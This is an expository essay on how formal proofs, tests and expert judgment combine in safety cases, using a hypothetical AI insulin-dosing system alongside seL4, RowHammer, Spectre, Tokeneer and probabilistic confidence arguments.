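# Mixing formal proofs with informal evidence in AI safety arguments

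## What is a safety argument, and what does a proof inside it show?

A safety case lays out the reasoning and evidence for believing that people can use a system safely enough for a stated purpose in a stated setting. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces the practice to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry had a formal version by 1965. Railways, aviation, medicine and defence now use safety cases too and, more recently, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks.

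Under the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, a safety case must make an argument that is "compelling, comprehensible and valid". Not every safety case meets that standard. Engineers call documents that merely rubber-stamp a decision "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues worry that AI developers could drift into it, because most AI safety cases so far rely on tests at release and include little about how the developers built the system.

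Bishop and Bloomfield (1998), in *A Methodology for Safety Case Development*, divide a safety case into claims, evidence, and arguments that link the two. A claim can also serve as evidence for a larger claim, so a safety case usually forms a tree, with the main safety claim at the top, sub-claims beneath it, and facts and assumptions at the bottom. There are three kinds of argument. A deterministic argument applies fixed rules to reach a true-or-false answer, as in a formal proof or an exhaustive test of a small circuit. A probabilistic argument uses statistics to reach a number, such as the mean time to failure. A qualitative argument relies on something only indirectly connected to the property being claimed, such as the skill of the staff, and expert judgment roughly fits this kind.

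Safety arguments for AI systems rely mostly on testing. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and finds that the most common pattern is a conditional claim, that the system is safe within stated limits, supported by test results. The paper uses expert judgment when the data are incomplete, and formal methods when a property can be stated precisely enough to prove. Few properties of a large neural network can be stated that precisely, because its developers train it and then find out what it can do.

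In an invented example, an AI system recommends insulin doses for a group of patients with diabetes. Too much insulin can lower a patient's blood sugar enough to kill them. The developers want to claim that the system is safe enough for these patients, and they offer three sub-claims, each with a different kind of support. They have proved that the software never outputs a dose above a fixed cap. They have tested the glucose sensor and found its readings accurate enough. Diabetes specialists have judged that doses under the cap do not seriously harm these patients.

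The proof could be very short. Suppose a neural network suggests a dose *d*, and a last line of ordinary code sends out whichever is smaller, *d* or the cap *C*. Since min(*d*, *C*) ≤ *C* for every possible input, nobody has to understand the network to prove the result, whereas tests could only have covered the inputs that somebody tried. But the theorem does not rule out doses that are too low. Software that always sent out zero would satisfy it, and a patient who depends on insulin can die without insulin. The theorem also does not limit how often the software sends out a dose. If the specialists considered only overdoses when they gave their judgment, no part of the argument covers underdoses.

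### Proofs, specifications and the trusted base

Ordinary mathematical proofs skip routine steps and rely on the reader's intuition to fill them in. *Formal Proof* (Hales, 2008) defines a formal proof as one in which every inference has been checked back to the fundamental axioms of mathematics. Such proofs are far too long for people to read when written out in full. Hales cites a calculation that writing just the number 1 in the primitive symbols of one well-known foundational system takes more than 4 trillion symbols. People therefore write formal proofs with a proof assistant, such as Lean, Isabelle or Coq. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (Hales, 2014) describes proof assistants as interactive software in which a person prepares a script of the proof and the program verifies it from the rules of logic and the axioms.

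The core of a proof assistant can be small. HOL Light, the one that Hales explains in most detail, has ten rules of inference and three mathematical axioms. Every theorem in it has the form

{*p*₁, …, *p*ₖ} ⊢ *q*

where the *p*s are assumptions and *q* is the conclusion. A user can build a theorem only from axioms, definitions and earlier theorems, by way of those ten rules. The result is always conditional: if all the *p*s hold, so does *q*. Whether they do hold, of an actual computer or an actual insulin pump, is outside the program's reach.

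The proof also cannot show that *q* is worded as intended. A specification is the precise statement of the property that a proof establishes. In the example, it is "for every input, the dose that leaves the software is at most *C*". The Lean reference manual distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof, which Lean can settle, from whether the theorem is the one its author intended, which Lean cannot. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with some of the best-known proofs in software, warn that formal proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

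A proof also has a trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the proof to apply but that the proof does not cover. For example, seL4 is a kernel, a program that controls which other programs may touch which parts of memory. Its developers have proved that its code behaves as its specification describes, and they have published what the proof takes on trust. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (for ARM processors) and about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel up must be correct, the hardware must work as the model predicts, and the processor's caches must be managed correctly. Devices that write to memory without going through the processor must be absent or well behaved. The proof also assumes that higher-order logic is consistent and that the proof assistant has checked this proof correctly. The developers think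 both are very likely to be true, and advise anyone who worries about the proof to worry about the assumptions about code and hardware instead.

A trusted base can shrink as proofs cover more of a system. The 2009 seL4 proof went only as far as the C code, so users had to trust the compiler that translates C into machine instructions. On some processors, a later proof also covers the translated code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. But seL4's developers accept that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain, and that people must check them by other means.

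The insulin system has its own trusted base, including the processor, the value someone typed in for *C*, and the pump. Suppose the software counts in units of insulin and the pump reads the same number as millilitres. At the usual strength of 100 units per millilitre, the patient gets a hundred times the intended dose, even though the theorem is still true. The proof's relevance to the patient depends on a modelling claim, which is an informal claim that a formal model, definition or specification matches the real thing it stands for. Here, the claim is that the number in the proof corresponds to the insulin in the syringe, and neither Lean nor any other proof assistant could check it.

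### Theorems about models, claims about the world

*BP: Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) argues that a better proof with a more detailed model could not close this gap, because a proof and a claim about a real system's security are different kinds of statement. A proof is deductive. It follows from axioms and rules, and it concerns a formal model of the system. The claim that a real system is secure is inductive, so people support it with observations, and observations can overturn it. Observations cannot overturn a sound proof because it concerns only the model, and for the same reason a proof alone cannot establish a claim about a real system. Somebody has to add the inductive premise that the system behaves as the model does, at least in the respects that matter for the property being proved.

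Attackers have exploited this in practice. Computer memory stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny cell, and the cells sit in rows. In *RowHammer*, Kim, Daly and colleagues (2016) summarize experiments in which they repeatedly opened and closed one row, as fast as once every 55 nanoseconds. Bits flipped in neighbouring rows, even though no program had written to them. Each opening drains a little charge from nearby cells, and as few as 139,000 openings could empty a cell before the chip's next routine refresh. When the experimenters instead read from a single address, which kept the row open, no bits flipped. Of 129 memory modules made between 2008 and 2014, 110 had the fault, including every module from 2012 and 2013. Researchers at Google's Project Zero then used it to take full control of a computer.

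Suppose a kernel has a proof that one program can never alter another's memory. The proof relies on a model in which a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it. This is false on a chip with the row-hammer fault, so an attacker can take control of the machine even though the theorem is still true of the model.

Spectre, a family of attacks that became public in January 2018, broke a subtler assumption. Programs often check that a number *x* lies within the bounds of a list before they look up item *x*. The processor may have to wait several hundred clock cycles for the length of the list to arrive from memory, so it guesses the outcome of the check and runs ahead. If the guess turns out wrong, it throws the work away and restores its earlier state. Designers had assumed that discarded work had no consequences for security. Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018), in *Spectre Attacks*,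 showed otherwise:

1. The attacker calls the code many times with valid values of *x*, so that the processor comes to expect the check to succeed.
2. The attacker then supplies an *x* outside the list. The processor guesses wrongly, reads a secret byte from beyond the end of the list, and uses that byte to choose an address in a second list.
3. The processor discovers its mistake and discards the results. But the item it fetched from the second list stays in the cache, a small, fast store of recently used data.
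4. The attacker times reads from the second list. The one fast read gives away the address, and so the secret byte.

By repeating this, Kocher and colleagues read the whole memory of a victim program. Murray and van Oorschot use a two-line bounds check of this sort as an example. One could model the code and its cache and prove that the code can disturb only the parts of the cache that hold its own variables. The proof would be sound, but they write that since 3 January 2018 nobody should have inferred from it that a real processor behaves that way.

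Neither assumption has to appear among the *p*s, where a reviewer could read it.

 A model's definition of memory, or of a processor step, can contain an assumption that nobody ever wrote down as one.

Researchers can repair a formal model when observation shows that it left something out, but the repaired model may still be incomplete. Morales (2026), in *Detecting speculative leaks with compositional semantics*, works with a formal model that includes speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before establishing whether they are needed, and with a tool that checks programs against that model. Mcilroy, Sevcik and Tebbi (2019), in *Spectre is here to stay*, proved one software defence correct for their own model of speculation, but also concluded that they knew of no comprehensive software defence on the hardware of the day. Google's Chrome browser moved to a different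 protection, keeping mutually distrustful code in separate processes. Murray and van Oorschot point out that another exotic processor feature missing from the models may appear next year.

None of this makes proof worse than testing, which also depends on assumptions. One common way to test software is fuzzing, or feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it fails. Fuzzing gives assurance only if the software in use never reaches a state that it did not reach in the tests, and Murray and van Oorschot put the chance of meeting that condition close to zero for any sizeable program. The assumptions behind a proof may well be more likely to hold, but that likelihood has to be estimated empirically, outside the proof.

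### The lesson of "provably secure" encryption

Luke Muehlhauser brought this point into AI safety in October 2013, in *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI worked on the mathematics of "Friendly AI", its term for a highly capable AI system that is good for people. Outsiders often thought MIRI was promising an AI proven to behave well, and Muehlhauser responded with examples from the history of cryptography.

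In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that an attacker could invert his encryption system only by factoring a very large number. Cryptographers called such systems "provably secure". The label misled people in three ways. First, Rabin's theorem ties the system's security to the difficulty of factoring, and nobody had proved that factoring is difficult. Second, the formal definition of an attack could be too narrow. Ron Rivest soon noticed that attackers could break the system much more easily if they tricked the user into decrypting a message they had chosen, and other attackers have used error messages, power consumption and stray radiation, which security proofs usually leave out. Third, the proof itself could be wrong. In 2007 a group of cryptographers published a digital signature scheme with a four-page security proof, and two years later another group broke the scheme and found the error in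 the proof.

Proof assistants have since helped a great deal with faulty proofs but very little with unproved assumptions or narrow definitions. Muehlhauser expected definitions to be the harder problem for AI, because a specification of "friendliness" would have to capture everything people care about. That would take a good deal of philosophy, which he thought humans were notoriously bad at. He concluded that no AI system could be provably friendly in the strongest sense, but that proofs could still increase people's confidence. He also summarized MIRI's message as the claim that such a system might work with a proof but definitely would not work without one. He gave no argument for the second, much stronger half of that claim.

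There is a good case for the more modest claim that a proof adds confidence. Murray and van Oorschot report that Gerwin Klein, who helped verify seL4, said its proof takes 7,500 lines of C code "out of the equation". A reviewer can leave those lines alone and spend the time on the assumptions. For the insulin system, the reviewer can stop looking for inputs that make the software send out too large a number. The sensor may still misread, the specialists may still be mistaken, and the doses may still be too low. This is a partial formalization, in which the developers have proved one sub-claim and left the others to tests and judgment. How much the proof strengthens the whole safety argument depends on how much of the danger lay in the part they proved, and on whether anyone looks harder at the rest.

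## How are proved and unproved claims joined in one argument?

A safety case can be too large for anyone to take in at once, so engineers often draw it as a diagram with a box for every claim. They mostly use one of two notations. The more common, according to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which was developed at the University of York in the 1990s. The other, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), comes from the London firm Adelard.

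In GSN, a rectangle holds a claim, a parallelogram holds the strategy for breaking that claim into sub-claims, and a circle holds a piece of evidence. Other shapes hold context, assumptions and justifications. CAE has nearly the same parts under different names. John Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, finds that the two differ more in emphasis than in their parts. A CAE author explains why the sub-claims are enough to establish the claim and under what conditions that reasoning is sound. A GSN author may connect a claim straight to its sub-claims if the link seems obvious, and Rushby warns that readers may then each imagine a different link.

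CAE also includes ready-made argument steps. One of them, substitution, carries a result over from one system to another that is similar enough. Engineers can use it to argue that what they proved about a model also holds for the real system. The claim that the model is similar enough to the real system then appears separately in the diagram, where a reviewer can challenge it.

### The insulin system as a diagram

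In GSN, the argument for the insulin system might look like this, with indentation in place of arrows:

- Claim: the system is safe enough for these patients.
  - Strategy: argue separately about the size of the dose, the glucose reading and the effect on the patient.
    - Claim: no patient receives a dose above the cap.
      - Strategy: prove this for a model, and show that the model fits.
        - Claim: the formula "min(*d*, *C*) ≤ *C* for every *d*" expresses what "no dose above the cap" means. Evidence: a review by engineers and doctors.
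        - Claim: the model matches the device. The processor runs the code as written, *C* has the right value, and the pump delivers the number of units that the software sends. Evidence: inspection, and tests with a real pump.
        - Claim: the formula is true of the model. Evidence: the formal proof.
    - Claim: the glucose sensor is accurate enough. Evidence: test results.
    - Claim: doses under the cap do not seriously harm these patients. Evidence: the specialists' judgment.

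The theorem appears in a single circle near the bottom of the diagram, beside two modelling claims. If either modelling claim is false, the theorem no longer supports the claim above it.

The branch with the proof follows a pattern from Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai of NASA's Ames Research Center. As *Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM* (Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues, 2020) describes it, anyone who uses a proof to claim that a system meets a requirement has to show that the formal model is a valid model of the system, that the formula correctly expresses the requirement, and that the model satisfies the formula. People usually have to review the model and the formula by hand.

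The diagram would not alert anyone to the missing claim about underdoses. GSN has rules about which shapes an author may connect, but no rule that the sub-claims must cover every danger.

### How much of the proof belongs in the argument?

The simplest way to use a proof is to write "formal proof" in the evidence circle and cite the file. Denney and Pai, in *Evidence Arguments for Using Formal Methods in Software Certification*, object that a reviewer then cannot see why the proof tool's output deserves trust, or whether it suits the claim it is meant to support. They propose recording the tool's reasoning in the safety case itself, and tried this on the autopilot of a drone called the Swift. The claim was that the software correctly computes the setting of the ailerons, the hinged surfaces that roll the aircraft, during descent.

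1. An engineer restates the claim in the formal language of AutoCert, a tool that analyses source code.
2. AutoCert works out what must hold at various points in the code and breaks the claim into smaller formal claims, until it reaches formulas that a theorem prover can handle. If it cannot break a claim down, a person has to inspect the code.
3. Automatic theorem provers prove the formulas.
4. Another program fills in a GSN template with the results and attaches it below the original claim.

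A reviewer can follow the argument from a sentence about ailerons down to individual proofs. Denney and Pai left the question of whether AutoCert itself works correctly to later work.

Basir, Denney and Fischer, in *Deriving Safety Cases from Automatically Constructed Proofs*, go a level deeper and turn the proof itself into a diagram. In their setting, every proof has the form

*D*, *A* ⊢ *P* ⇒ *C*

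where *C* is the safety condition and *P* is what the program guarantees just before it. *D* is the "domain theory", a set of axioms about arithmetic, arrays and the like, and *A* is a set of assumptions about the particular system. Software derives *P* and *C* from the code, but people write *D* and *A* by hand. The theorem prover ignores this difference and treats them all as premises. Basir and colleagues separate them again and mark the ones that the proof actually used. One of their proofs turns out to depend on an engineer's assumption that a certain number in the code stands for an angular velocity. An engineer can check that without understanding the proof.

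Basir and colleagues are mainly worried about contradictions. If something in *A* contradicts something in *D*, a prover can derive any conclusion, including that the program is safe. The result is a vacuous theorem, one that is true only because its conditions can never be met. Checking the proof again would not help, since every step is correct. They write that bugs in theorem provers are very rare, while mistakes in the domain theory are much more common. Their diagrams give a reviewer a shorter list of places to look for a contradiction, but do not rule one out.

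The diagrams also contain far too much detail. Basir and colleagues admit this about a direct conversion, and they collapse routine steps to make it readable. Rushby would leave the steps out altogether. He sees a formal verification as a calculation, like a simulation of the air flowing over a wing, and thinks it should enter the safety case as "an atomic item of evidence". The surrounding argument should cover why the formula matches the claim, why the model matches the real program, and why the tool can be trusted. Rushby seems right about the steps, which a machine checks better than a reader can. But only people can judge whether the assumptions are true, so a safety case could list the ones a proof used and leave out the rest of the proof.

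### Tokeneer: a machine-checked argument about a door

Foster and colleagues built Isabelle/SACM, which keeps the whole argument inside the proof assistant Isabelle. SACM is an industry standard for storing such arguments. The claims are ordinary English sentences that can link to theorems, definitions, documents and people. Isabelle checks that each linked item exists and has the right type. If a later change to the model breaks a proof, the error can also appear in the argument. Users can also label a claim as assumed or as still needing support.

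Foster and colleagues tried it on Tokeneer, a system that guards the door to a secure area. A visitor presents a card, the system checks the card and usually a fingerprint, and the door unlocks. The original developers had written a formal specification and passed an independent security evaluation, but had argued only semi-formally that the specification met its six security requirements. Foster and colleagues rebuilt the specification in Isabelle, with 60 state variables and 38 top-level operations, and proved three of the six:

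- The door unlocks only for a visitor with valid credentials or for an administrator in the role of guard.
- An alarm sounds if the door stays open too long.
- The settings change only when an administrator is logged on.

Proving the requirement about unlocking meant adding facts that the original specification lacked, such as that a visitor about to be let in has either a valid fingerprint or a certificate that replaces it. Two requirements about audit records were left for later.

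The remaining requirement was that the door unlocks only at about the times when the visitor may enter. The original documents proposed a formula for this, but the system's internal clock never moves during the operation that the formula describes, so a statement about time would hold trivially. Foster and colleagues explained the problem and did not count the requirement as proved.

Several parts of the argument stayed informal. Foster and colleagues proved properties of the specification but did not extend the proofs to the detailed design, the program code or the physical door. In the argument about unlocking, they labelled the claim that the formula expresses the English requirement as "assumed" and left it to review. The requirement about settings shows why such a review is needed. Under that requirement, settings change only if an administrator is logged on, but the theorem is that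 they do not change while no administrator's card is present. A card can be present before anyone has logged on, so the theorem is weaker than the requirement. Other parts of the model probably close the gap, because changing the settings also takes a command that only a logged-on administrator can give, but a reader has to notice the gap.

Isabelle/SACM checks links and types but not whether one claim follows from another, so it would not detect a faulty inference. The published argument about unlocking seems to contain a small example. It lists "the system satisfies the requirement" as a premise and "the formula can be verified" as the conclusion, which is backwards. Isabelle raised no error because both are claims, so the types fit.

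### An inspection rover

In *Integrating Formal Verification and Assurance*, Bourbouh, Farrell and colleagues built a safety case for a hypothetical rover that drives around an indoor grid, visits spots that are hotter than expected, avoids obstacles and recharges when necessary. They used several verification tools and combined the results in the safety case. The rover had three main requirements.

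| Requirement | What they proved | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| The rover never runs out of battery | True of the navigation system, provided that its components behave as specified | Whether a real battery drains as the model predicts |
| The rover never hits an obstacle | The planner never routes the rover through an obstacle on its map | Whether the map is right: they had no formal model of the vision system, so they could not prove the requirement for the whole rover |
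| The rover visits every hot spot it can reach | True on grids of up to 4 × 4 squares | Larger grids, where the analysis had not finished after several days |

The safety case has four sub-claims under the battery requirement: the formula matches the English sentence, the verification tool is trustworthy, the descriptions of the design in the different tools agree with one another, and the tool's result is valid. People had to check by hand that the formula matched the sentence, and that the descriptions agreed wherever no automatic check was available. The whole argument also depends on the rover determining its location correctly, which Bourbouh and colleagues could not verify formally and would leave to physical tests.

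Mark Thober's *Lifting Formal Proof to Practice via an Assurance Case* separates proof from evidence at the same point, for a device that keeps a drone below a height limit. The proof covers everything up to the sensors. For the sensors, there is only evidence of how they have behaved under various conditions, which Thober combines with the proof numerically.

### Formalizing the argument itself

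In these examples a proof serves as evidence, and people judge the argument built on top of it. Some researchers want to formalize the argument as well. For the insulin system, an author could write

cap holds ∧ sensor accurate ∧ capped doses harmless ⇒ system safe

and have a proof assistant confirm that "system safe" follows from the three sub-claims. It would follow, because the author has just supplied the rule that says so. This is easy to confuse with the proof about the cap, since a machine checks both. But the proof about the cap tells us something about the software, whereas the formalized argument tells us only that some sentences follow from others.

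Rushby makes the best case for being strict about such steps. He divides a safety case into evidential steps, which go from evidence to a claim, and reasoning steps, which go from sub-claims to a larger claim. Evidential steps always involve some doubt, but Rushby wants every reasoning step to be deductive, meaning that the larger claim must be true if the sub-claims are. All the doubt then lies in the evidential steps. The reasoning steps can be written in plain English, although a theorem prover can help check them if they are written in logic.

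His argument concerns steps that fall short of this standard. Suppose that sub-claims *p*₁ to *p*ₙ only suggest a conclusion *c*. Either some missing assumption *a* would make the step deductive, or the step is a fallacy. If the author knew anything about *a*, it would be irresponsible to leave it out. So the author knows nothing about *a* and cannot tell how large the doubt is.

That last inference does not always hold. A company might know from its accident records that its hazard lists usually miss something, and roughly how often, without knowing what the current list has missed. Rushby could reply that the author should then add the sub-claim "the list of hazards is complete" and present the records as evidence for or against it. This would at least let a reviewer see the doubt.

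The rule works well on the insulin system. A reviewer looks for a defeater, a specific reason to doubt the step, by imagining a case where all the sub-claims are true but a patient is still harmed. The software that always outputs zero is such a case, so the step fails until the developers add sub-claims about doses that are too low or too frequent. Eventually they must also add a sub-claim that they have overlooked no other danger, which no proof will establish. Rushby accepts that there may always be unknown conditions, but thinks reviewers will look harder at a step if its author says that the listed conditions are the only ones that matter. He calls the proposal radical and writes that it remains to be seen whether it is feasible.

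Patrick Graydon asks in the subtitle of *Formal Assurance Arguments* whether such arguments are "a solution in search of a problem". Graydon already knew of the step from "we looked for hazards adequately" to "we have identified all hazards", and comments that it only relocates the uncertainty. Rushby would presumably agree, since that is the purpose of the step. They disagree about whether it helps anyone find mistakes, which is an empirical question.

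Graydon surveyed twenty papers that proposed formalizing safety arguments or similar ones. Six of them claimed or implied that machine checking would justify more confidence in the conclusion, but none gave substantial evidence for this. Graydon also doubts that machine checking would catch the mistakes people make. A program can find an error in the form of an argument, such as a conclusion that also appears among the premises, but not an error that depends on what the words mean. In one of Graydon's examples, a logic program derives that the Desert Bank is next to a river from the premises that banks are next to rivers and that the Desert Bank is a bank, although "bank" has a different meaning in each premise.

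Graydon cites a review by Greenwell and colleagues that found 45 fallacies in three safety arguments, none of them strictly an error of form. In 16 cases the reasons did not suit the claim, in 10 the language was ambiguous, and in 5 the argument left out key evidence. Three arguments are a small sample, and Graydon points out that nobody knows how often human reviewers miss formal errors. Still, the review is the only evidence in the survey about which errors occur, and it suggests that a proof checker would have found few of them.

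This supports Rushby's rule more than it supports machine checking. A reviewer who asks whether the sub-claims really entail the conclusion should discover when "the reasons do not suit the claim". But the reviewer has to understand insulin or aircraft to see this, and a theorem prover adds little help. Graydon credits Rushby as the only author in the survey to say openly that the benefit was a hypothesis that needed testing.

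None of this counts against using proofs as evidence, since Graydon left papers about that out of the survey. Case studies of that use do show a benefit, though much of it came from writing the specifications rather than from the finished theorems. Bourbouh and colleagues report that requirements that had looked straightforward raised many questions once they had to state them precisely. Foster and colleagues found the clock that never moves. However, both teams were reporting on their own methods, and neither compared the results with what a careful reader of the same documents would have found. Tokeneer's original developers already knew that their specification lacked some facts needed for a proof, but had decided that adding them would take a lot of time and do little for assurance.

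Graydon proposed experiments that could settle whether formalizing a safety argument helps. In one, two groups of volunteers would check the same argument, one looking for every kind of fallacy and the other only for those a machine cannot catch. Researchers would compare how long the groups take and count the formal errors people miss. Another experiment would test whether managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors can still follow an argument once it is written in symbols. If the symbols cause them to make more mistakes than the proof checker catches, formalizing the argument would make the system less safe.

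## How much confidence can a proof add to the whole argument?

A proof of one sub-claim should remove some of the doubt about the whole safety argument. A reviewer can estimate how much by putting a number on the doubt about each sub-claim. Confidence in a claim is the reviewer's probability that it is true, and doubt is the rest, so 95% confidence leaves 5% doubt. These numbers are personal judgments, and researchers disagree about whether to rely on them.

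### Claims that must all hold

Suppose a reviewer of the insulin system has 5% doubt that the software keeps every dose under the cap, 5% doubt that the glucose sensor is accurate enough, and 20% doubt that doses under the cap are harmless. The argument fails if any of these sub-claims is false. The probability of that is at most the sum of the separate doubts:

P(at least one sub-claim is false) ≤ 5% + 5% + 20% = 30%

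This holds whether or not the doubts are independent. If two sub-claims could fail together, the sum counts that case twice, so it can be too high but never too low.

Now the developers prove the sub-claim about the cap, and the reviewer's doubt about it falls from 5% to 0.1%. This lowers the bound from 30% to 25.1%. But the reviewer may also have 2% doubt that the specification is right, which raises the bound to 27.1%, about a tenth lower than it was before the proof.

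The reviewer had only 5% doubt about the cap, so a proof about it could have removed at most five percentage points of doubt. A clinical study that halved the doubt about the specialists' judgment would have removed ten.

The actual probability may be lower than the bound, but it cannot be lower than the largest single doubt, 20%. If the doubts are independent, the probability is 27.8% before the proof and 25.6% afterwards, including the doubt about the specification. If the cap and the sensor could fail only in cases where the specialists were also wrong, the probability is 20% before the proof, and the proof does not lower it.

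The bound also covers only the sub-claims on the list. Because the insulin argument leaves out underdoses, the reviewer should add an entry for doubt about whether the three sub-claims are enough, and the proof does not reduce that doubt.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, worked through an example about AI. The main claim was that a dangerous AI function would be out of service within a week. It rested on three sub-claims:

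- Monitoring detects every novel cyber attack within a day (48% confidence).
- The developers update the safety case within five days of detecting an attack (81%).
- They take the system offline within a day of finding that the main safety claim no longer holds (56%).

The doubts add up to 115%, so the sum bound gives no information. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, point out that each figure can be read as confidence in one step, given that the earlier steps have succeeded. Multiplying them is then correct and gives about 22%. If somebody proved that the shutdown step always works, the result would rise only to 39%, because confidence in the monitoring would still be 48%.

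### When the argument itself may be wrong

Some safety arguments conclude that a disaster is extremely unlikely. For these, the chance of a mistake in the argument can matter more than the number it arrives at. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that a risk report gives the probability of harm only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The probability that people need is

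P(harm) = P(harm | argument sound) × P(argument sound) + P(harm | argument unsound) × P(argument unsound)

Suppose a safety argument gives a disaster a probability of 1 in a billion. Suppose also that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the disaster is 1% likely if it is flawed. The possibility of a flaw then adds 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000, to the probability of disaster. That is 10,000 times the argument's own figure, so it makes up nearly all of the total risk.

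Refining the one-in-a-billion estimate would therefore be pointless. Even a theorem that the disaster is impossible would, by itself, only set P(harm | argument sound) to zero, and the total would still be one in 100,000. To reduce the risk estimate, a proof has to make a flaw in the argument less likely.

Ord and colleagues look for flaws in an argument's theory, model and calculations. Proof assistants are best at catching calculation mistakes, which are common. Even in hospitals, where a dose error can kill, studies suggest that about 1–2% of drug administrations involve one. Ord and colleagues think one mistake per 1,000 simple calculations is a reasonable estimate for risk analysts. One analysis of whether a particle collider might turn the Earth into "strange matter" used about 30 steps to put the risk below two in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a calculation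 or modelling error, the whole analysis would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed.

Five years after the collider began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in this analysis that checking the calculations would not have exposed. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence that such collisions are safe, but people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived, even if most planets had not. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still found the risk to be tiny. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, a flawed model did cause harm. The designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because their model had left out the contribution of lithium-7, and fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman.

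If calculation errors account for half of the 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, a perfect check of every calculation lowers the total risk from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200,000. The remaining risk comes from possible flaws in the theory and the model.

This correction matters only for very small risks. If an argument gives a 10% chance of harm, a slight chance that the argument is flawed hardly changes the estimate. Ord and colleagues also admit that P(harm | argument unsound) is very hard to estimate, since a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

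Ord and colleagues argue that adding a second, independent argument lowers the chance that all the arguments are flawed. This is their reply to the objection that no argument could ever be good enough, because every argument might be flawed. Physicists combined arguments in much this way when they considered whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole. They argued that any such black hole would evaporate. In case it did not, they argued that it could not lose its electric charge, so we would already have noticed similar black holes made by cosmic rays. In case that was wrong too, they used the survival of very dense stars to argue that it would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth.

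### A proved backup

Engineers also build systems with more than one line of protection. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in the UK has two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of code, and its target was at most one failure per 1,000 times the reactor needs to shut down. The backup is much simpler and does not depend on software.

Programs tend to fail on the same demands, even when separate teams wrote them, because some demands are harder than others. Experiments with software have shown that it is unsafe to estimate how often two systems fail together by multiplying their failure rates. If each fails on one demand in 1,000, both may fail together on more than one in a million.

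Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which multiplying is legitimate. They call each of the two systems a channel, and they call a channel "possibly perfect" if it is simple enough that it might never suffer a critical failure, however long it runs. For the complex channel A, they use the probability *p*A that it fails on a random demand. For the simple channel B, they use the probability *p*B that it is not perfect. The argument has four steps:

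1. If B is perfect, it never fails. So the whole system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, which is that it fails whenever A does.
3. Imperfection is a property of B as a whole and does not vary from one demand to the next. So for someone who knows *p*A and *p*B, a failure of A on one demand gives no further information about whether B is imperfect.
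4. Therefore, the probability that the system fails on a random demand is at most *p*A × *p*B.

In the insulin system, the neural network is channel A, and the line of code that applies the cap is channel B. The software sends out a dose above the cap only if the network suggests one and the cap fails to stop it. If the network suggests such a dose one time in 1,000, and there is a 1% chance that the cap has a fault, the risk of sending one is at most one in 100,000 per dose. The cap has divided that risk by at least 100. This looks far better than the small improvement in the sum of doubts, but it is a narrower result because it leaves out the sensor and any harmful doses under the cap.

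Channel B may be imperfect even if its proof is valid, because the specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby therefore treat the proof as evidence that *p*B, the probability that B is imperfect, is small. They consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for a channel that has passed thorough analysis.

Nobody knows *p*A or *p*B exactly, and an assessor's beliefs about them may be linked. Suppose an assessor thinks there is an even chance that the developers misunderstood the requirements. If they understood them, *p*A is 0.1% and *p*B is 1%, but if they didn't, *p*A is 10% and *p*B is 50%. Multiplying the averages gives a risk of 1.3%, but averaging the two products gives 2.5%. The first figure is nearly 50% too low because it ignores the fact that a misunderstanding makes both channels worse.

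Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability *C* for mistakes that would defeat both channels. The bound is then about *C* + *p*A × *p*B, provided that *C* covers every link between the assessor's beliefs about the two channels. In their example, *C* is one in 100,000, *p*A is one in 1,000 and *p*B is one in 100, so the total is two in 100,000. Better proofs soon stop helping because they don't reduce *C*. Lowering *p*B to one in 10,000 would only reduce the total to slightly more than one in 100,000. British nuclear guidance recommends that assessors never claim a probability below one in 100,000 for faults that affect both channels. In the insulin system, *C* would include the chance that the pump reads units as millilitres, which would make even a correctly capped dose far too large.

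Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo found another way to handle linked beliefs, which is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor might be 95% confident that *p*A is below one in 10,000, and 90% confident that *p*B is too. The assessor can then be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below one in 100 million, however the two beliefs are linked.

### Tests and proofs about the same system

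A safety case can also combine tests and a proof of a single system with no backup. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models a claim that such a system fails on fewer than one in 1,000 demands. The tests rely on an oracle, which decides whether each output is right, and the proof relies on the specification. Either could be wrong, and a mistake in one makes a mistake in the other more likely if the same people wrote both or if both were based on the same documents.

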